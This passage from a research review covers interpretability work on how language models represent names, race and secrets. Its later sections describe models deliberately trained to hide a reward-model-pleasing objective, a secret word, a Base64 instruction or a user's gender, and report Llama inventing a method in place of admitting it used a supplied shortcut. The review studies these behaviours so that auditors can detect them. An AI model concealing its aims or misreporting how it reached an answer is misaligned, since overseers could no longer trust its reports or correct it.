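The results also depend on the strength of the steering. The team added the feature's direction multiplied by 400 to 550, which is about twice the length of the whole activation. They print Gemma's replies about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, at thirteen strengths. With no steering, the reply gave Berlin as his birthplace. The replies at 200 and 300 were refusals, but the one at 500 described him as a professional soccer player, although the dataset covers only basketball. The reply at 700 was a request for the correct spelling of his name. Adding more of the "unknown" feature therefore doesn't always make the replies more cautious, and the false soccer claim occurs at a strength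 within the range the team used.

### How the features affect recall

When Gemma recalls a fact about a name, its early layers collect information about that name at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues examined two such heads in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

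Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for names the model knew, and raising the known-name feature increased it. As a control, the team compared each feature with ten random features on 100 prompts. The table shows in how many comparisons the chosen feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
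|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The one clear failure is the top unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B, although the second-ranked one passed nine of its ten tests.

If the features work this way without steering, the model may refuse because its attention heads copied too little information about the person from the name to the position where it chooses its first word. Features for the person's field could still be active at the name, so seeing them there would not show that the model had the fact ready to write when it refused.

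### The same features at their ordinary strength

It is less certain that they work this way without steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the main experiment on 400 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised the rate of declining from 33% to 79%, so the original finding holds. They then set the feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of its natural range. The rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the far higher value that steering reaches raised the rate by 12 points.

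A second experiment swapped values between questions. Che and Li paired each question about an unknown name with a similar one about a known name, and copied the feature's value from the first into the second. Let *r*ᵤ be the rate of declining for unknown names, *r*ₖ the rate for known names, and *r*′ₖ the rate for known names with the copied value. The share of the difference that the feature carries over is

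$$\rho = \frac{r'_k - r_k}{r_u - r_k}$$

A share of 1 would mean copying this one value makes the model treat known names exactly like unknown ones. They also copied values the other way, from known names to unknown ones, and measured how much of the difference disappeared. They repeated both experiments with a simpler unit that needs no SAE, the average difference between activations on known and unknown names.

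| Unit | Copying the unknown name's value in | Copying the known name's value in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-name feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-name feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four shares for the SAE features is clearly different from zero. We know the test can detect large effects because a set of 147 features for subject-verb agreement in a very small model scored about 0.95 in both directions.

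Llama declined 44.75 points more often for unknown names than for known ones. Copying the unknown value into questions about known names produced about 40 of those points, but the reverse swap removed only about 3. This small reduction matches the trouble Ferrando and colleagues had getting Llama to answer. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network may compensate when someone edits a single token. If so, the 3-point reduction understates what the direction normally does.

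As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the effect of strong steering is a poor guide to the feature's role in ordinary behaviour. The unknown-name feature detects unfamiliar names and can force a refusal, but most of Gemma's ordinary refusals seem to depend on something else. The SAE may have divided familiarity among many features, so that changing one has little effect.

### Declining as the default

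Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made up the name Michael Batkin and asked Claude which sport he plays. Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball.

In the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default because features that respond to the general format of a user questioning an assistant switch them on, whatever the subject. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. Claude answers about Jordan because recognising him turns the default off, whereas nothing turns it off for Batkin.

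The team tested this by switching on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude then said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Batkin doesn't exist, so a steered answer can be consistent without reflecting real knowledge, although consistency is sometimes taken as a sign of it.

The same circuit can fail without any steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Recognising his name probably suppressed the "can't answer" features, although Claude couldn't recall a title. It then guessed a famous paper from the right field.

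Together with the work on Gemma, this suggests how a model can decline while relevant associations are active:

1. Early layers combine the tokens of a name, and features for associated topics become active there.
2. Other features respond to how familiar the name is.
3. The format of the question switches on "can't answer", and familiarity reduces it.
4. If enough of "can't answer" remains, the reply begins with an apology, whatever topics are active.

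Suppose, using invented numbers, that the format of a question adds 3 to the "can't answer" signal, that recognising a name subtracts up to 4, and that the model declines if the total is above zero. For Batkin the total is 3, so the model declines. For Jordan it is 3 − 4 = −1, so the model answers. Half recognising a researcher's name might subtract 2, which leaves 1, so the model declines. Features for cybersecurity may be strongly active for that researcher, but they don't affect the total. For Karpathy the total is −1 again, so the model answers even though it lacks the fact it needs.

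A refusal of this kind isn't concealment, because nothing in this process compares a fact with a reason to hide it. The account doesn't rule out concealment in other cases, and it combines evidence from different models. Lindsey and colleagues also traced only a few prompts, so it isn't known how many of Claude's refusals come from this circuit.

Declining to answer may not be the default in every model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. Just before the first word of each reply, they subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance from the highest logit among all other tokens. A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and its sign matched whether the full reply gave an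 answer in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

The team traced this preference to a small share of each model's attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5%. The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on these parts chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 points more often than the models did. The models therefore contained usable evidence that a question was unanswerable but often answered anyway. This is a mismatch between a model's internal features and its answers, as is an association that is active inside the model but missing from its answers.

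Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature of this kind in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. In ordinary text, it fires on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on statements that something remains under investigation. When they compared a random wrong answer from Gemma with a random right one, the feature was more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, which is well above chance but far too weak to judge any single reply.

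Llama's activations also contain information beyond the decision to decline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to predict whether Llama would answer trivia questions correctly. On one benchmark, PopQA, the probe beat the best prediction from the question's text by 24.9 points. Llama declined 62.9% of these questions, and declining counted as a wrong answer, so the probe might only have been detecting refusals. But its lead was still 20.8 points without the declined questions, so most of the lead came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

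### Facts that a model ranks first but doesn't write

Telling whether an answer will be right is different from having the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how many facts models have but fail to express. They asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it wasn't among them.

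They define knowledge as ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, score both, and count how often the correct one scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that the team trained on the model's activations for other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher *K* than every score based on output.

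One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put the correct one first in only three pairs, because Gemma was much more likely to write "BMW". Ranking them by asking Gemma whether each answer was true put the correct one first in five pairs, and ranking them with the probe did so in all eight.

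On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best output score. For example, if the best output score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was true recovered much of what the probe found. Similarly, Transluce conceded about Carlini that asking Llama to guess also reveals the association.

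For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can contain a fact that never appears in its answers. It is poor evidence of withholding, because the models gave other answers, mostly wrong ones, rather than declining, and nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to avoid the right one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

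How much the models "know" in these cases depends on how "know" is defined. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. Both ranked above the wrong answers, so *K* was 1, but a person who gave those odds wouldn't claim to know the answer. The probe could also be responding partly to whether a name is familiar. Some wrong answers to a question about someone's spouse may be invented names, whereas the correct answer that the team added is a real person, so such a probe would tend to rank it first. Comparing the correct spouse only with other real people would test this.

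The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the team included the correct answer among the candidates. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on correct answers that the models rarely generate.

### A race feature in clinical notes

With groups of people, the main question is whether an association affects decisions it shouldn't. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two Gemma 2 chat models for features that predict whether a hospital patient is Black or white. They used discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature already had a description about African-American people.

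In the smaller model, that feature fired on "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The larger model's feature showed similar associations.

Ahsan and Wallace first had a language model write new feature descriptions from clinical text, because the public ones were misleading in medical contexts. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart valve replacements, and one about highway development fired on terms for blood vessels, apparently because of the word "bypass". Comparing the public descriptions with a medical answer would have wrongly suggested that the model was processing content about roads and cars.

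A feature that fires on both "African American" and "cocaine" is suggestive, but may only reflect topics that occur together in text. To test its effect, the researchers gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, so making a patient's race more prominent isn't enough to produce the effect.

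The models' written reasons never mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. The researchers had made the change that altered the answer, so they knew these reasons left out the cause.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers picked the steering strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to how unnatural the text became, which favours a large result. The prompt also told the models to state the patient's race first. After steering, the smaller model always wrote that the patient was Black, and the larger one did 78% of the time, so the later "yes" could partly be a response to the model's own statement of race. Writing the race into the summary, without steering, would show what the models do with a real patient.

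In another experiment, a bias appeared without steering. The researchers asked the model for 500 short patient histories for each of several conditions and counted how many featured Black patients. They then repeated the test with a request to avoid stereotypes, and again with the race feature set to zero.

| Condition | No change | Request to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
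| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the request for all three conditions. This is good evidence that the feature affects which patients the models invent, since it was at its natural strength before the researchers removed it.

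On more realistic tasks, removal had almost no effect. The models judged whether a patient's history contained signs of a condition, or decided whether a patient in pain should get medication. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". The size of the shift in the logit difference due to race ranged from 0.15 to 0.51. For a model that was otherwise undecided, a shift of 0.15 would raise the chance of "Yes" from 50% to about 54%, and a shift of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%. The direction also varied, and on pain medication the larger model was less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients than for white patients, while the smaller one was more likely to.

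Setting all the race features to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other, left the effect of race unchanged in three of the five tests. In the other two, the effect fell by 0.03 and 0.05. Removing such features from five layers at once didn't help either. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the effect in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected.

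Race was written into these cases and did affect the answers, so the models must have represented it somehow. The effect ran either through features that nobody had labelled as racial or through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in longer notes. If so, an auditor who switched off every feature labelled as racial and saw no change in the answers could wrongly conclude that race didn't affect them.

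### "Black" and "white" in Llama 3

A missing concept can matter as much as an active one. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. For the explicit questions, they asked how far the model agreed that black is related to, say, a revolver. For the implicit ones, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". They also tested associations with guilt and general negativity.

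| Share of answers linking black with the negative item | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit questions | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model should score close to 0% on the explicit questions and 50% on the implicit ones. Alignment nearly eliminated the stereotype in answers to explicit questions but made it much stronger in answers to implicit ones.

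The aligned model may have processed "black" and "white" as colours. When the implicit questions used names associated with Black and white people, such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%. When the prompt explicitly presented the words as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no hint.

To check this inside a model, the team used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They wrote a prompt asking whether a masked word refers to race or colour, then replaced the activations at that word with ones from "black" and "white" in the implicit questions. This raised the aligned model's probability of "color" relative to "race" by 0.188 on average. In the unaligned model it lowered that probability by 0.022, which is close to neutral. Activations from the personal names moved the aligned model strongly towards "race", so it could represent race when the context made it clear.

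Sun and colleagues propose that alignment taught the model to avoid biased answers when it detects race, but made it less likely to detect race in ambiguous wording. They tested this by inserting activations taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit questions. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changes to early layers worked best, and changes after layer 18 had little or no effect. Training the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the rate to 42.4%.

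Ahsan and Wallace tried to reduce bias in clinical tasks by removing race, while Sun and colleagues reduced bias by adding race. Both approaches could be right because the tasks differ. A doctor's assistant doesn't need to use race when it looks for fibroids in a patient's history, but a model that pairs "black" with "guilty" may need to account for the possibility that the words refer to people.

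The explanation has a gap because the team did all of the patching and intervention on the 8B model, while the large contrast appeared in the 70B model, which gave biased answers to 8.1% of explicit questions and 91.4% of implicit ones. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit questions even after alignment. Its safeguards were therefore weak even when race was the obvious subject, so it is a poor model for studying safeguards that fail only when race is ambiguous. The team also inferred that a safeguard switched on from the drop in biased answers, rather than observing it directly.

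It is also unclear what the implicit test measures. If the model represents "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may reflect the colour of guns, and pairing it with negative words may reflect an old symbolism of dark and light. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, regardless of what produced it. This standard is reasonable for judging how an answer affects readers, but it gives much weaker support for claims about what the model associates with Black people, and their own evidence from the activations is the best reason to doubt those claims.

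## Models trained to keep a secret

Nobody knows exactly what Llama had learned about Nicholas Carlini, so an interpretation of its neurons can't be checked against the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to know a secret and not reveal it. They then know the right answer and can count how often an interpretation method finds it. They can also apply the method to a copy of the model without the secret and discard any findings that appear in both models.

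### A hidden objective

The best-known model of this kind is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2025. Its secret concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that advise seeing a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

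Leaving a few preferences out of training tests whether a model has learned a general aim of pleasing reward models or just a list of habits. If it also acts on preferences it has only read about, it has probably learned the general aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of the preferences, it also acted more often on the five they had left out.

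The documents also give the model a reason to keep the secret. One supposed preference of reward models is to give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. A model that aims for high scores should therefore avoid the subject.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its secret, and three found it.

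### Why the SAE's training data mattered

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how language-model agents repeated the audit. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and agents often fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The search and interpretability tools were crucial to their success. Anthropic had developed the agents on this model, so the rates may be lower on other models.

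The agents' interpretability tools included an SAE. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents.

An SAE has a limited number of features, so it is unlikely to form one for the preferences of reward models if its training text never mentions them. But an SAE trained on documents that mention them may work mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating passages.

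The Llama copy is a partial exception. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They added up each feature's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, number 30277, fired where the model acted on its secret preferences. It fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

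In the original Llama, the same feature fires mainly on chemistry and other technical content, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor reading a description based on those passages would have learned nothing about reward models. The researchers recognised the feature's importance because they already knew the secret, and they say they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't.

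### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the fixed list of features with ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start as copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives one activation **x** and writes a text *z*, which is under 500 tokens long. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an estimate of the activation, **x̂**(*z*). Training tries to make the average squared distance between them small:

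$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(z)\|^2$$

The team report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where **x̄** is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

An NLA that always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average activation is off by 0.5 and the NLA by 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

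The team fed each activation to the verbalizer by substituting it for one token in a fixed prompt used to elicit a description. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off at the layer under study. A learned linear map plus a constant turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the estimate.

A plain copy of a model responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The team therefore first trains the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries. They cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of the passage that matter most for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this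 warm-up alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. The closer that vector is to the original, the higher the description's reward, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like those with the highest rewards. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The trained NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

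The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check for such a code in the finished NLAs, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

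The team also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". This is reasonable evidence that the rabbit was part of a plan, but it doesn't confirm the description's other claims.

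### The audit with NLAs

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the Marks model to compare NLAs with SAEs. They trained both on generic text without the synthetic documents, and gave an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned of its odd preferences as documented flaws of reward models, and not just find the chocolate in the recipes.

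Agents with an NLA could win without access to training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and read in the resulting description that the behaviour was an instance of known reward-model biases. Some descriptions also named the Oxford study. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whichever other tools the agent had. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connects them.

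NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining text, because these agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. These agents did better than the ones that could search everything, which looked mostly at data from later training, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from that stage.

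The choice of layer favoured the NLA. The team placed it just before the middle of the model, at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The SAE had the same advantage, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular habits, but never reward models.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model with the secret, so it had already been trained on the Oxford documents. It could mention the study because the activation contained it, or because the activation contained a recipe with too much chocolate, which the verbalizer had learned to associate with the study. The difference matters for claims about what was active during the answer, though it might not matter to an auditor, since the study must be somewhere in the model in either case. One could test for it by giving the same verbalizer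 activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was never trained on the documents. Any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records. According to the description, the passage cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

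The team had another model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

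These results all concern claims that anyone can check against the text the model was reading. Claims that a model "suspects a test" or "wants to hide its reasoning" can't be checked this way, and they could well be less accurate than claims about Korean history. The rules about themes and repetition are sensible guides to such claims, but no one has shown that they work for them.

Repetition is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Activations at neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, so a verbalizer that misdescribes one could easily make the same mistake on the next. Ten mentions of the Oxford study in ten adjacent descriptions are therefore far from ten independent observations.

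Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still describe the activation incorrectly. If a verbalizer mentions the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" whenever the subject is Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that these words indicate Korean history, and training then rewards the false detail because it helps reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, yet simple linear classifiers did better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

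Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the standard method, unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Rewarding descriptions for distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations, rather than for recovering a single activation, slowed this growth. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that performance improved on every auditing test at first, but got worse on some with long training. Bazzani and Mossing's versions of the method, which can combine information from several layers and positions,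 made fewer false claims.

### Models that hide a word, an instruction or a user's gender

A single secret word is much easier to score than a secret objective, where someone has to judge whether an auditor's report has captured it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one word, such as "smile", without writing it. The word doesn't appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

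One way to look for the word is the logit lens. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for words. If "smile" scores highly halfway through the model but never appears in the text, it may be the secret. The researchers compared the logit lens with several methods that use only the model's text, and with an SAE, matching its most active features to words. They tried each method on ten responses per model and counted how often it found the word at least once.

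| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Logit lens, one guess per response | 35% |
| SAE, one guess per response | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per response | 75% |
| SAE, five guesses per response | 55% |
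| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

A method gets five guesses on each of ten responses, so it can propose up to 50 words, which makes the 75% less impressive than it looks. The best method did not need access to the model's activations, because hints are supposed to reveal the word.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the team's follow-up paper, adds two secrets that are harder to guess from the text. One model follows an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a simple encoding, but never reveals the instruction. Another answers questions about health or clothes as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

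In each trial, a smaller model read a conversation and tried to guess the secret, with or without help from one of the methods. The table covers prompts that directly asked for the secret. The figures for the instruction are scores for how close the best of five guesses came.

| Help given to the guesser | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1% | 26% | 87% |
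| Words closest to the SAE features | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Words closest to the activation itself | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret is" | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 7% | 97% | 98% |

Guessing the gender at random gives 50%, so the SAE descriptions added a lot of information there. They did much worse on the instruction. No internal method was best for all three secrets, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which one to choose. Making the model write the user's next message worked best in every column.

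When prompts asked a model for hints about its secret word, the logit lens raised correct guesses from 42% to 84%. When they asked for the word itself, the same method reached only 4%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to give the word without thinking of it, in which case the word is missing from the activations as well as from the answer. The same could happen when a model declines to identify a person, so the absence of relevant features during a refusal is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

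As a control, the researchers kept the conversations about hints the same but took the activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret. With the logit lens, correct guesses fell to 19%, well below the 42% without help. The useful information therefore came from what the model had learned in training, not from the wording of the conversation.

An earlier draft of the study made internal methods look better than they were. The secret-word and gender models had been trained only on data connected with their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in their activations. The team then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, and this removed much of the internal methods' advantage in the secret-word case.

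*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) later tested a different method on these models. An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept activations as input and answer questions about them. It resembles an NLA's verbalizer, but it learns from questions with known answers and responds to whatever the researcher asks. Although it was not trained on activations from any model with a secret, it found the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the hidden instruction in 59%, compared with 52%. For the hidden instruction, starting the model's reply for it still worked far better.

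### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce, the lab behind Monitor, has tried to combine features with an assistant that answers questions. In a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reads the activation at each token and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, a modified copy of the model, receives these concepts and a question, but never the original activation. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Llama 3.1 8B.

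Unlike an SAE, the encoder learns concepts that help predict what comes next. The team split web texts into pieces of 16 tokens, encoded Llama's activations on one piece, and trained the decoder to predict the following piece from the concepts. Then they trained the decoder, but not the encoder, to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit an answer.

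To test the decoder on a secret, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for each of the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, which Llama hadn't memorised. They then included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and Llama used it. When they asked Llama whether it had taken any shortcuts, it tended to make up a clever method. The decoder was much better than Llama at revealing the hint.

The best version in this test read the whole activation instead of the 16 concepts, so it lacked the bottleneck that makes the decoder's answers possible to check. The activations also came from the user's message, which contains the words "top-secret shortcut", so the decoder may have detected that someone offered a shortcut, not that Llama used one. Adding a hint that Llama ignores would help show which it detected.

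Other results are harder to interpret. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a dangerous request, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. The team supports the decoder's answer by noting that a concept related to legal contexts was highly active for 48 of 50 such requests, but the concept's description begins with "tokens like '.'", so it may be active on almost any text. The question to the decoder was also leading, since it asked whether the assistant was more worried about the user or itself. The team didn't claim to know the true reason for the refusals.

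Huang and colleagues also compared their concepts with SAE features. They added directions for 58 known concepts, such as oceans and denim, to Llama's activations. Both methods reliably found at least one related description, but the SAE found more that were directly relevant. They conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best source of concepts.

### Features of concealment and confession

An independent researcher looked for signs of concealment itself, whereas all of the methods above look for the content of a secret. The analysis, published on a forum, used the data that Sheshadri and colleagues released with their Llama copy of the Marks model. The data contain 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. Of the 65,536 features in a public SAE, 43 differed significantly in activity between the two groups of responses.

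For each response, the researcher averaged the activations over all its tokens and encoded the average with the SAE. A *t*-test then compared the two groups on every feature:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are a feature's average values in the concealing and confessing responses, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n* is 3,573. Testing 65,536 features at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,277 false positives if none of them really differed. The researcher therefore divided 5% by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction) to get a threshold of about 0.00000076.

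This threshold guards strictly against chance results, but with so many responses, a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations is enough to pass. If the values were roughly bell-shaped, a feature with that difference would be higher for the concealing response in only 53% of random pairs. For the most significant feature in the published list, the figure would be about 58%, so neither feature would be much use for judging a single answer.

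The write-up also contains mistakes. It describes a paired test, which would compare the two responses to each prompt, but the published code treats the responses as two unrelated groups. One of the five examples listed as passing the threshold doesn't pass it. The code counts differences in either direction, although the text says all 43 features are stronger during concealment. Finally, an SAE is trained on the activations of single tokens, so activations averaged over a whole response are an unusual input for it.

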